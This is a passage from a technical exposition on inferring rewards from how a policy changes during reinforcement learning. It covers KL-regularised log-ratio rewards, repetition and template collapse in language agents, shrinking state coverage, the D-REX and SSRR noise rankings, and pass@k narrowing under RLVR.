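The average over trajectories from the early policy is $-\text{KL}(p_E \,\|\, p_L)$, which can't be positive, while the average over trajectories from the late policy can't be negative. So the late policy scores at least as well as the early one on the inferred reward, whatever made the policy change. In the left–right example, the averages are 0.19 for the late policy and −0.22 for the early one.

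For a checkpoint $p_t$ between the two, the average predicted return is $\text{KL}(p_t \| p_E) - \text{KL}(p_t \| p_L)$, which rises as the learner moves from the early policy toward the late one. An observer who plots this return over training will see a convincing learning curve. If the early policy is the initial policy, the curve's final height is the late policy's KL divergence from the initial policy, which measures only how far the policy has moved.

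An agent trained on the reward $\log(\pi_L/\pi_0)$ would also behave as expected. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ that keeps it near $\pi_0$, its best policy is proportional to $\pi_0\,(\pi_L/\pi_0)^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, it reproduces the late learner exactly. With $\beta = 0.5$, it moves further in the same direction, choosing right 94% of the time instead of 80%. This is the simplest form of reward extrapolation, and it works equally well whether the shift from $\pi_0$ to $\pi_L$ was random or reflected a real preference.

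### When the log ratio does recover the reward

There is a case in which reading the log ratio as a reward is exactly right. Suppose that training maximises expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from a reference policy, and that it reaches the optimum. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) writes the optimal policy as

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

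where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see that this is the optimum, expand the divergence between any policy $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. Multiplied by $-\beta$, it equals the training objective minus $\beta \log Z(x)$, which doesn't depend on $\pi$. Maximising the objective is therefore the same as bringing the divergence from $\pi^*$ down to zero. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

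If the early policy is the reference and the late policy is the optimum, the first term is $\beta$ times the late-to-early log ratio, and the second depends only on the prompt. The log ratio therefore recovers the exact difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, but it can't compare answers to different prompts, because each prompt has its own unknown constant. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) uses the same relation one token at a time, where the log ratio gives the long-run value of a token, up to a term that depends only on the text so far.

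In the two-action example, with $\beta = 1$, an even reference policy, and rewards of 0.85 and 0, the optimum is (0.7, 0.3). The log ratios are 0.34 and −0.51, and adding $\log Z = 0.51$ to each recovers the rewards. If the reference had been (0.7, 0.3) and the policy had stayed there, both log ratios would have been zero. The observer would have correctly inferred no preference, because the log ratio cancels tendencies already in the reference.

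A learner could have stayed at the reference policy and incurred no penalty, so at the optimum the gain in expected reward must be at least $\beta$ times the divergence. In the example, expected reward rises by 0.17 and the divergence is 0.08. If the reward is independent of the answer, the optimum is the reference policy itself, where the divergence is zero. A KL curve that levels off well above zero under a correctly working penalty is therefore much better evidence of a reward that depends on the answer than a curve that climbs without a penalty.

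The guarantee depends on the policy having reached the optimum. A curve that is still climbing shows that it hasn't, and resetting the reference moves the optimum. A penalty with the wrong gradient can lead the policy somewhere else. If engineers drop the penalty, there is no finite $\beta$ to put in the formula, and the best policy places all its probability on the highest-scoring answers. With an idealised learner, the reward can still be read from the log ratio before the policy reaches the optimum. If each update multiplies the probability of every answer by $e^{\eta r}$, for a small constant $\eta$, and then renormalises, the log ratio after $t$ updates is $\eta t r$ plus a constant for each prompt. Real updates only approximate this because they use sampled answers and shared weights.

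Any policy $\pi$ that puts some probability on each answer the reference can give is optimal for the reward $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, however the policy came about. A model that drifted through noise therefore has an implicit reward as well defined as that of a model trained to convergence, so an observer can't check the assumption of optimality from the policy and its reference alone. Checking it takes other evidence, such as a plateau under a known penalty, or a comparison with random-reward runs to show how far the policy moves when there is nothing to learn.

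## Repeated actions and repeated text

A policy that has moved away from its starting point often repeats itself more. One way to measure this is the chance that two independent draws from the policy in the same state give the same action:

$$C(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)^2.$$

In this section, "agreement" means that chance, and "repeat rate" means the share of steps on which the action is the same as the one before it. The two are easy to confuse, but only the agreement is closely tied to entropy.

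### Agreement and repeat rate

A policy that picks between two actions with equal probability has an agreement of 0.5. For probabilities of (0.7, 0.3) the agreement is $0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58$, and for (0.9, 0.1) it is 0.82. The entropies of these three policies are 0.69, 0.61 and 0.33 nats. With two actions, entropy determines agreement, so agreement adds no information beyond entropy.

Agreement and entropy track each other less closely when there are three or more actions. The policy (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) has both higher agreement and higher entropy than (0.5, 0.5, 0). But agreement can never be less than $e^{-H}$, so two actions sampled from a policy with an entropy of 0.1 nats must match at least 90% of the time. An observer who already tracks entropy learns little more from agreement.

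The repeat rate can differ between policies with the same entropy and agreement. For example, one agent might always go left while another alternates between left and right, with the state showing which move comes next. Both policies have zero entropy and an agreement of 1, but their repeat rates are 1 and 0. In general, the chance of a repeat at step $t$ is $\pi(a_{t-1}|s_t)$, the probability of choosing the previous action again in the new state. Its average equals the agreement if there is only one state and the policy has no memory. Otherwise, a policy that becomes more certain can repeat itself more or less often, depending on what the task requires.

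Once a policy favours repeating, small changes in probability have large effects. If a language model that has just written a phrase writes it again with probability 0.9, it will produce the phrase ten times on average before moving on. At a probability of 0.99, the average is a hundred times. A modest, steady drift in the probabilities could therefore look like a sudden increase in looping text.

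### Concentration under an uninformative reward

Agreement can grow even if the reward does not depend on the action. Take a learner with one state, two actions and an adjustable score, or logit, for each action. It goes left with probability $p = \sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the left logit minus the right logit. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, samples an action, receives a reward $R$ and adjusts the logits in proportion to $R$. With learning rate $\alpha$, the logit difference changes by

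$$\Delta z = \begin{cases} +2\alpha R\,(1-p) & \text{after going left,}\\ -2\alpha R\,p & \text{after going right.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose that $R$ has the same distribution whichever way the learner goes. The learner goes left with probability $p$ and right with probability $1-p$, so the average change is

$$2\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[R]\,\big(p(1-p) - (1-p)p\big) = 0.$$

The more likely action gets more updates, but each of them is smaller, and the two effects cancel. The squared change does not average zero. It comes to $4\alpha^2\,\mathbb{E}[R^2]\,p(1-p)$, and because the change itself averages zero, the cross term in $(z + \Delta z)^2$ drops out:

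$$\mathbb{E}[z_{t+1}^2] = \mathbb{E}[z_t^2] + 4\alpha^2\,\mathbb{E}[R^2]\,\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)].$$

The expected square of the logit difference $z$ therefore rises at every update unless the reward is always zero. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and rewards of 1 or −1 chosen by coin flip, each early update adds 0.0025 to the expected square. After 400 updates, the typical size of $z$ is a little under 1. At $z = 1$, the learner chooses the more likely action 73% of the time, and its agreement has risen from 0.5 to 0.61.

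Left will be the favourite in about half the runs and right in the other half. Twenty such learners would share no preference for a direction, but most of them would become more repetitive.

Many methods subtract a baseline, an estimate of the average reward, from $R$. The argument still holds if the baseline does not depend on the action. If every reward equals its baseline, the policy stops changing, as happens in GRPO when all answers to a question earn the same reward. The argument also requires fresh samples from the current policy. It can fail when clipped updates use older samples, which matters for language-model runs with random rewards.

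A growing expected square doesn't prove that the policy concentrates on one action, since a few runs with an enormous $z$ could account for all of the growth. A typical run's behavior depends on the size of the updates near the extremes. In this learner, updates shrink there because $p(1-p)$ goes to zero, so a policy that drifts to an extreme changes more slowly and stays there longer. For small learning rates, the probability of the rarer action in a typical run falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of updates. With the numbers above, it reaches about 1% after around 20,000 updates. The learner can still drift back to even odds, but it spends a shrinking share of its time there.

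### Forces that push the policy back

An earlier analysis of a similar learner appears to contradict this. Fabbricatore and Palyulin (2022), in *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning*, approximate learning with two actions by a drift-diffusion equation, which gives the probability $x$ of one action an average velocity plus random noise. The velocity is

$$u(x) = \alpha\,x(1-x)(r_1 - r_2) + \tfrac{\alpha^2}{2}(1-2x)\,m,$$

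where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the mean rewards and $m$ is a positive number that depends on the size and variance of the rewards. They name the two terms after forces in population genetics. The "selection" term favours the better action and vanishes if the mean rewards are equal. The "mutation" term pushes $x$ towards one half, and it does not fade at the extremes. At $x = 1$ it still equals $-\alpha^2 m/2$.

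Some of this push comes from measuring probabilities instead of logits. At $z = 3$, the learner goes left 95.3% of the time. Raising $z$ by 1 takes this to 98.2% and lowering it by 1 takes it to 88.1%, for an average of 93.1%. The average probability moves towards 50% even though the average logit difference stays at 3. The REINFORCE learner above still concentrates despite having the same tendency.

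The rest comes from the learning rule. Fabbricatore and Palyulin study the natural policy gradient, which divides each update by the Fisher information, here $x(1-x)$. The logit difference then changes by $\alpha R/x$ after the first action and by $-\alpha R/(1-x)$ after the second. The average change is still zero under an uninformative reward, so the expected square of the logit difference still cannot fall. But updates after the rarer action now grow as the policy nears an extreme, and can move it away again.

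If both rewards have mean zero and the same variance, the leading terms of their equation imply that the distribution of $x$ eventually becomes uniform between 0 and 1, so the average agreement rises from 0.5 to two thirds and stays there. In their simulation with zero-mean rewards, the probability started at 0.5 and wandered like a particle in Brownian motion. The equation assumes small changes in the logits, so it is unreliable very close to 0 or 1, where the rarer action's probability is no larger than about the learning rate times a typical reward.

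For plain REINFORCE, there is a more suitable equation in Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*. Their subject is how agents learn to cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but the equation also covers a single round in which the reward ignores the action. In that case the velocity is

$$2\alpha^2 S\,x^2(1-x)^2(1-2x),$$

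where $S$ is the average squared reward, and the noise also vanishes at the extremes. This agrees with the calculation for the two-action learner. In units of $\alpha^2 S$, the push towards the middle falls from 0.035 at $x = 0.75$ to 0.0002 at $x = 0.99$. Over the same range, the mutation term for the natural policy gradient grows from 0.25 to 0.49.

An uninformative reward therefore makes the policy concentrate if the updates vary around zero and shrink as the policy becomes certain. This does not necessarily happen under the natural policy gradient, or if an entropy bonus keeps pulling the logits together.

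### When agreement is the reward

Some training runs do reward repetition. In label-free reinforcement learning, which uses no reference answers, a language model answers each question several times, and every answer that matches the majority earns a reward. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) analyses why this often helps at first and then fails.

The analysis starts with one question that has two possible answers. Suppose the model samples three answers and gives the first option with probability $p$. An answer with the first option earns the reward unless both other samples disagree, which has probability $(1-p)^2$. An answer with the second option goes unrewarded with probability $p^2$. The difference in expected reward is $p^2 - (1-p)^2 = 2p - 1$, and the average update to the logit is proportional to

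$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

The average push is zero at $p = 0.5$, and at $p = 0.7$ it is 0.084 in favour of the option the model already prefers. Unlike the random-reward learner, which had no average push, this one is pushed steadily towards its own majority answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

Training on many questions can amplify a lean that they share, which is worse than only hardening the model's existing answers. In Ding's model, each question has its own parameter, and all questions also share one, which in a language model could stand for a tendency towards a particular number or format. Each of $N$ questions receives only $1/N$ of the training, so its own answer hardens slowly if $N$ is large, but the shared parameter collects updates from all of them. Even a small shared lean towards one option grows while the questions are undecided, which here means that neither option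 has a probability above 79%.

With few questions, each one settles on its own answer before the lean matters. With many, the lean has time to take over, and the model ends up giving the same answer to everything. The number of questions at which this begins is approximately

$$N_c \simeq \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln[F^\star/F(a)]},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared parameter, $\delta$ is the size of the initial lean, $a$ is the model's initial confidence and $F^\star \approx 0.096$ is the largest value of $F$. In simulations with $\lambda = 0.1$ and an initial preference of 62% on every question, the threshold was about 536 questions. Across separate sweeps of $\lambda$ and of the initial confidence, it ranged from 60 to 8,740. Below the threshold, accuracy stayed near its initial level of 80%. Above it, accuracy fell to chance while the majority-vote reward went to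 1.

Agreement within each question rises towards 1 in both cases, so neither agreement nor entropy for individual questions can reveal the collapse. Detecting it requires comparing answers to different questions. If there are two options and each is favoured on half the questions, the answers to two random questions match about half the time before the collapse and always after it.

Ding also trained a small Transformer to judge which of two groups of three digits has the larger sum. No run collapsed when a symmetry constraint removed the shared direction. When Ding put back a shared bias about as strong as the network's response to its own training examples, almost every run collapsed. Predictions based on the theory's quantities before training matched the outcome in 71% of cases, no more often than a rule that always predicted collapse. The evidence from language models is second-hand.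 Ding cites 2026 experiments by He and colleagues in which sets of up to 128 problems did not lead to collapse and sets of 512 or more consistently did.

An observer who concluded from such a run that the model's goal was to agree with itself would be right, but the same conclusion would be wrong for the two-action learner with random rewards, whose agreement also rises.

### Echo traps and templates in language agents

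Language agents that act over several turns can repeat stock reasoning. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on three small games: a choice between two slot machines, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Frozen Lake, in which the agent crosses a slippery grid. Each batch had 16 attempts from each of 8 starting states, and training ran for up to 200 rounds. On the slot machines and Sokoban, scores improved and then collapsed.

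Early in the slot-machine runs, the model reasoned in varied ways about what the machines' names might mean. Later it repeated fixed phrasing, a failure that Wang and colleagues call the "Echo Trap". They found the repetition by comparing early and late answers, and tracked the collapse using entropy, gradient size, and the spread of rewards among attempts from the same starting state. With PPO on Frozen Lake, the reward spread dropped sharply at step 40 and the average reward collapsed at step 90. On the slot machines, the reward spread reached its lowest point around step 70, before the reward peaked at step 120.

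A shrinking spread of rewards is an ambiguous sign of repetition, because the spread also shrinks when an agent succeeds every time. On Frozen Lake, performance was still near its best when the spread fell. An intervention gives better evidence that uninformative attempts contribute to the collapse. Training only on the 75% of starting states with the most varied rewards delayed the collapse on Frozen Lake from step 100 to step 140, and with only 50% the collapse did not occur.

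*EvoTrainer* (2026) defines an echo trap differently, as a coding agent's episode that lasts more than 60 turns and earns no reward for correctness, which is easier to count. In one training run of the SWE-4B agent, the average number of turns rose from about 36 to 76, the number of degenerate episodes rose from 23 to 194, and the validation score rose from 29.7 to 33.3. This combination is the most likely to mislead an observer. However, the count of degenerate episodes also includes those in which the agent gave up early or never edited any code, and a long failed episode need not be repetitive.

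The most direct measurements concern reasoning that stays the same from one input to the next. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this "template collapse" and describe it with a standard identity for an input $X$ and the reasoning $Z$ written in response:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X).$$

Entropy curves normally track $H(Z|X)$, the variety of reasoning for a single input. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning depends on the input. A model with twenty interchangeable stock passages can keep $H(Z|X)$ high while $I(X;Z)$ falls to zero. Its reasoning would vary when it was asked the same question repeatedly, but it would reuse the same passages for different questions.

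To estimate the mutual information, Wang and colleagues take each piece of reasoning and calculate how likely the model would have been to write it for every prompt in the batch. They then count how often the likelihood is highest for the true prompt. If the reasoning is pure template, this happens only by chance, or 1.6% of the time with 64 prompts. In runs with Qwen2.5-3B, the estimate fell well before task performance did, while the entropy stayed high. A related estimate had a modest correlation of 0.39 with success across runs, while the correlations for entropy were slightly negative, between −0.11 and −0.14.

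They attribute the decline to weak reward signals. If all attempts at a prompt earn nearly the same reward, the task contributes little to the update, and the KL penalty and entropy bonus, which take no account of what a particular prompt requires, dominate it. To test this on Sokoban, they sorted prompts by how much the reward varied between attempts and trained a separate model on each quarter:

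| Prompts used for training | Success rate | Mutual-information estimate | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward variance | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest reward variance | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

The reasoning depended less on the input when the reward distinguished less between attempts. Entropy did not follow this pattern, and the model with the most generic reasoning had the second-highest entropy. The rise of templates in these runs is therefore partly a sign that the model had little to learn from the reward, which is nearly the opposite of learning a goal from it.

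There is little evidence that the repeat rate itself rises steadily, because reward spread, turn counts and mutual information measure repetition only indirectly. None of them measures how often a reasoning model gets stuck in a verbatim loop. For robots and game agents, the two-action calculation gives a reason to expect agreement to rise, but it is not a measurement and does not predict the repeat rate.

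### Repetition as an inferred goal

Some of these measures are easier to observe than others. Anyone reading a language model's text can see repeated phrases. An observer who sees only a robot's states may still be able to infer repeated actions from its motion. If the robot moves left by the same distance three times in a row, it has probably taken the same action three times. This inference can fail because a robot pushing against a wall looks much like one standing still. Estimating agreement, like estimating entropy, requires many visits to the same state, and detecting templates requires answers to many different prompts.

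The repeat rate is easy to write as a sum of per-step rewards, where the reward is 1 whenever the current action matches the previous one. This requires the state to record the previous action or enough motion to reveal it. Agreement, like entropy, cannot be written exactly as a fixed reward. The nearest substitute is $\pi_L(a|s)$, whose average under the last checkpoint is that checkpoint's agreement. Mutual information compares reasoning across prompts and has no natural per-step form, although a reward for one particular template would have one.

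Agreement tends to rise when entropy falls, and it can do so across many runs even if each learner settles on a different action. The repeat rate doesn't consistently rise or fall. It rises when a learner discovers that it should hold down one button, and falls when a learner discovers that it should alternate its legs. The onset of template-like reasoning also varied with the game and the training method, so time labels from a single run could favour repetition more strongly than labels pooled from many runs.

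An agent trained only to repeat its last action would usually be easy to distinguish from one trained on the actual task. It would press one button forever, or write one phrase until it ran out of space, while the other agent would still finish some of its tasks. The two would be much harder to tell apart in a game where holding one direction is the best strategy, because both would do the same thing.

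## Shrinking coverage of states and solutions

A policy that favours some actions usually ends up favouring some places too. Coverage measures how much of the environment a policy reaches. The simplest measure is the number of distinct states in a batch of trajectories. Another is the effective number of states,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_s d(s)^2},$$

where $d(s)$ is the share of visits that go to state $s$. The sum is the chance that two random visits land on the same state, which is the previous section's agreement with states in place of actions.

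If a learner visits the ten states of an environment equally often, the effective number of states is 10. If it comes to spend 55% of its time in one state and 5% in each of the others, the sum of squares is $0.3025 + 9 \times 0.0025 = 0.325$, and the effective number drops to about 3.1. A count of distinct states may hardly change. In 100 independent visits, the expected count is 10.0 before the shift and 9.9 after. In ten visits, it is 6.5 before and 4.6 after. Because the count depends on the number of visits, an observer has to use the same number from every checkpoint. If the states are images or joint angles, hardly any state recurs exactly, and both measures depend on how coarsely the observer groups similar states.

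### When coverage grows and when it shrinks

A learner that doesn't know where the reward is wanders. Once it finds a rewarded route, training makes detours less likely, and the states along them drop out of its trajectories. Coverage can grow before that. For example, a game agent that loses within seconds sees only the opening screens, but it reaches later ones as it learns to survive. Measuring coverage only in the later part of such a run would show a steady decline.

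Policy entropy can fall while coverage grows. Suppose an agent walks along an endless corridor, moving one cell left or right at each step. If it picks directions at random, it visits about 16 different cells in 100 steps. If it always goes right, it visits 101. Switching from the first policy to the second lowers entropy from 0.69 nats to zero and increases coverage about sixfold.

Suppose the corridor is closed at both ends and has ten cells, and the agent stays put when it walks into a wall. If the agent is equally likely to go left or right, it spends equal time in every cell in the long run. If it goes right 80% of the time, it spends three quarters of its time in the rightmost cell, and the effective number of states falls from 10 to 1.7. Policy entropy falls only from 0.69 to 0.50.

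### A place that looks like a goal

T-REX cannot learn coverage as a reward, because a count of distinct states is not a sum of per-state rewards. Take three two-step trajectories, AA, BB and AB, which contain one, one and two distinct states. To rank AB below the other two, a reward $g$ would need $g(A) + g(B)$ to be less than both $2g(A)$ and $2g(B)$. That is impossible, because the average of two numbers cannot be lower than both. It cannot be higher than both either, so $g$ cannot rank AB above the others. The same argument applies to the effective number of states, which is also 1, 1 and 2 here. As with the greatest height reached in an episode, a per-state reward can work only if the state includes a record of what came earlier in the episode.

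The late-to-early log ratio of visits, which the opening section derived for single states, does give each state a fixed number. If the learner starts with uniform visits and ends with the 55% favourite, the ratio is

$$\log\frac{0.55}{0.10} = +1.7 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log\frac{0.05}{0.10} = -0.7$$

for the favoured state and for each of the others. The observer therefore does not infer a taste for visiting fewer states. It infers that the learner wants to be in one particular state. An agent trained on this reward will go there and stay if it can, which brings the effective number of states down to 1, further than the learner ever went.

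As in the left–right example, a learner with a real goal could produce the same trace. Pooling more runs helps distinguish drift from a goal, because if ten learners each drift to a different state, the log ratio of their pooled visits is zero everywhere.

Even when runs agree, the learners may not have a goal. Suppose the reward in the closed corridor is uninformative, and half the learners drift to going right 80% of the time while the other half drift to going left 80% of the time. In the pooled data, each end cell gets 37.5% of the visits and has a log ratio of +1.3, while the middle cells have log ratios of about −4. The observer would conclude that the learners prefer the walls. A random-reward run would reveal the mistake, because learners would gather at the walls there too.

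The experimenter can also change the environment. If the reward comes from an object in the favoured state, and the object is moved while training continues, a learner with a goal should eventually visit the new location instead. If its usual route is blocked, it should find another, even a longer one. We would not expect either change from a learner that merely drifted. An observer who cannot intervene can look for learners that start from different places. If they reach the same cell from several directions, by different movements, that is better evidence of a goal than if they gather where one habitual movement ends.

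### D-REX: a ranking by noise

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, rank trajectories by noise instead of training time. Their method, D-REX, first trains a policy to copy a few unranked demonstrations (behavioural cloning). It then replaces varying shares of the policy's actions with random ones, ranks the less noisy trajectories higher, and uses T-REX to learn a reward from the ranking. The method assumes that the demonstrator does better than chance and that more noise means worse performance. For simulated robots, they used 20 noise levels with five trajectories each. For Atari games, they used five levels, from 2% to 100%, with 20 trajectories each.

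The argument about time labels also applies to noise labels. In a game with four actions, a clone with 2% noise takes its preferred action with probability 0.985, compared with 0.25 under pure noise. The log ratio of these probabilities is +1.4 for the preferred action and −3.9 for each of the others, whatever the true reward is. The labels therefore describe how the clone differs from a random agent, and any information about the task must come from the demonstrations.

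Brown and colleagues expect adding noise to show which features are relevant. A feature that is more common in clean trajectories probably adds to the reward, and one that is equally common at every noise level probably doesn't matter. But noise also disrupts habits of the demonstrator that are unrelated to the task, so those would get positive weight too. They also calculate that about seven random comparisons are enough to rule out 99% of the candidate rewards. That calculation assumes the comparisons are labelled by the true reward and drawn from all possible trajectories, whereas D-REX's comparisons all come from mixtures of one cloned policy with random actions. If two rewards both fall steadily as noise increases, these comparisons can't rule out either one, however many trajectories the method generates.

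D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, though each result is the best of three training runs. The researchers also trained agents that received +1 for every time step, to check that D-REX had learned more than a bonus for staying alive.

| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | +1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
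| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

Agents rewarded only for survival (the +1 agents) beat the best demonstration in three games. Enduro and Seaquest are more informative, because an agent in these games can prolong an episode indefinitely by doing nothing. The +1 agents scored close to zero in both, while D-REX learned to play them.

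However, without a further correction, the learned reward often gave a small positive amount just for staying alive, and some agents sat at the start screen collecting it. The researchers added four recordings of an idle agent to the bottom of each game's ranking, so a person supplied the information that idling is bad. A little noise could also help. Clones with no noise often got stuck, for example by failing to launch a new ball in Breakout, so the lowest noise level for Atari was 2%.

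D-REX agents did far better than the clone in most tasks, though they should have performed about as well as the clone if D-REX had learned only to avoid noise. On HalfCheetah, the clone scored −116 and the D-REX agent 973. An agent can outperform the clone because the learned reward depends on states. The network gives high scores to states that the clone reaches more often than its noisy copies do, and a new agent can spend more time in those states than the clone did. This improves performance if those states also earn high reward in the task itself. It did not help in Pong, where the D-REX agent scored below the clone's 8.6.

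### A repair to the noise ranking

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, object that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels and ignores their size. Take three trajectories with increasing noise and predicted returns $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$. The loss for each pair is a convex function of the gap between its two returns. With $r_1$ and $r_3$ fixed, the total is lowest when the two inner gaps are equal, so

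$$r_2 = \frac{r_1 + r_3}{2}.$$

Noise levels of 0%, 50% and 100% therefore lead to the same spacing as 0%, 1% and 100%. The theorem assumes the three returns can vary independently, but a real network scores many trajectories with the same weights, so the distortion may be smaller in practice. For robots, D-REX also skipped pairs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3.

Chen and colleagues then added noise to trained agents in five Atari games and five robot tasks. Performance fell along an S-shaped curve whose position and steepness varied with the task. A four-parameter sigmoid explained 99.6% of the variation on average, compared with 81.2% under D-REX's assumption.

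Their fix, self-supervised reward regression (SSRR), estimates this curve without access to the true reward. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), another inverse method, first learns a rough policy and a rough reward from the demonstrations. SSRR adds noise to the policy, scores the resulting trajectories with the rough reward, and fits a sigmoid to the scores. It then trains a new reward network so that each trajectory's predicted return matches the sigmoid at that trajectory's noise level.

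SSRR's learned rewards correlated with the true reward at 0.94 on HalfCheetah, 0.94 on Hopper and 0.97 on Ant, compared with 0.85, −0.02 and 0.62 for D-REX. (The paper's introduction gives D-REX 0.80 on Hopper, which matches a version trained on AIRL's trajectories.) The curve does not account for the whole gain, because SSRR also used trajectories from a variant of AIRL that adds noise during training. With the same trajectories, D-REX reached 0.88 on Hopper, though only 0.20 on Ant. When SSRR used the cloned policy instead, its correlation on Hopper was −0.05.

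SSRR does not show whether the learned reward reflects the task or the absence of noise. The final target depends only on the noise level, so two trajectories with equal noise get the same target even if one succeeded and the other failed. A year later, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay themselves named two drawbacks of noise in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (2021). The damage depends on whether the noise occurs in a critical state, and noisy copies of one policy show only a limited range of bad behaviour. The second drawback is a coverage problem, because the reward network is trained on few of the states that a new agent might reach. Their replacement degrades trajectories systematically, and its learned rewards correlated with the true reward about as well as those learned from noise, or better.

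### Solving a problem in many attempts

The dispute about coverage in language models concerns which problems a model can solve at all. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1 - (1-p)^k$. Suppose a model starts with a 5% chance of solving each problem per attempt, so its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@256 is practically 100%. If training raises that chance to 90% on half the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest, pass@1 rises to 45% while pass@256 falls to 50%.

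Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder version of this pattern under RLVR. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a competition mathematics set, and tested it on 821 other problems from the set and on MATH500, an easier benchmark. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@256, in percent.

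| Training steps | Training problems | Held-out problems | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

Pass@1 rose throughout. Pass@256 fell steadily on Omni-MATH, but on MATH500 it rose before it fell. In a comparison of six algorithms, pass@256 on the held-out problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and three finished slightly above the base model's 69.1%.

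Yue and colleagues also tested models that other groups had trained. The base models overtook the trained ones once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, one base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On a block of coding problems, the trained model failed four that the base model solved, and solved one that the base model failed.

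Lower entropy explains only part of the loss. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which spreads out its token probabilities, until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model then solved slightly more problems, but still fewer than the base model.

### Gains and losses question by question

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared base and trained models question by question, because an overall pass@k can hide which questions were gained and lost. With up to 16,384 attempts per question, ProRL-1.5B-v2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from a long RLVR run, solved 48 questions that its base model never solved and failed to solve 175 that the base model did. Losses outnumbered gains in all eight of the paper's comparisons between a model and its starting point. A question that a model solves once in several thousand attempts can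 go unsolved by chance in another set of attempts, but chance alone would produce roughly as many gains as losses. Chance could explain the 23 losses and 16 gains of one 14-billion-parameter model, but not the 175 losses and 48 gains of ProRL-1.5B-v2.

Many large improvements in accuracy came without any increase in coverage. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but the original model also solved every question when both models had 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, the ProRL model scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the original model. With 1,024 attempts, the ProRL model scored 30% and the original model 40%.

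Wu and colleagues also followed a DAPO run through its checkpoints. On OlympiadBench, pass@256 fell from 88.0% to 79.7% over 300 steps. On AIME 2025, it rose from 70.0% to 73.3% at some intermediate checkpoints and ended at 66.7%, but each problem there is worth 3.3 points, so both scores are within one problem of the starting score. Further training does not always narrow coverage. In a comparison using the same base model and dataset, supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on written solutions, maintained or increased coverage on all six benchmarks, while DAPO lowered it on four.

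Entropy was again a poor guide to coverage. ProRL's model became less certain about its next token, with average entropy per token rising from 0.44 to 0.52. Yet its final answers became more consistent, with their entropy falling from 1.30 to 0.66.

### Replies to the narrowing claim

One objection is that the base models were guessing. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reproduces the crossover in pass@k, but finds that base models often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. It therefore counts a correct answer only if another language model approves the reasoning, and the trained model scores well by this stricter measure. But guessing can't explain all of the base models' successes. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the problems it solved least often in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics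 problems, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems. The crossover also appeared in coding, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) tested statistically for the crossover in four trained models, using 1,060 new competition problems. It confirmed a crossover in the two models with 1.5 billion parameters but not in the two with 7 billion. In separate controlled runs on 3,000 new problems, GRPO lost coverage from about 200 attempts onward, while supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead of the base model throughout. Small tests can't support strong claims either way. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning does not expand what a model can solve, but it bases this on a drop in pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, a difference of one problem out of 30.

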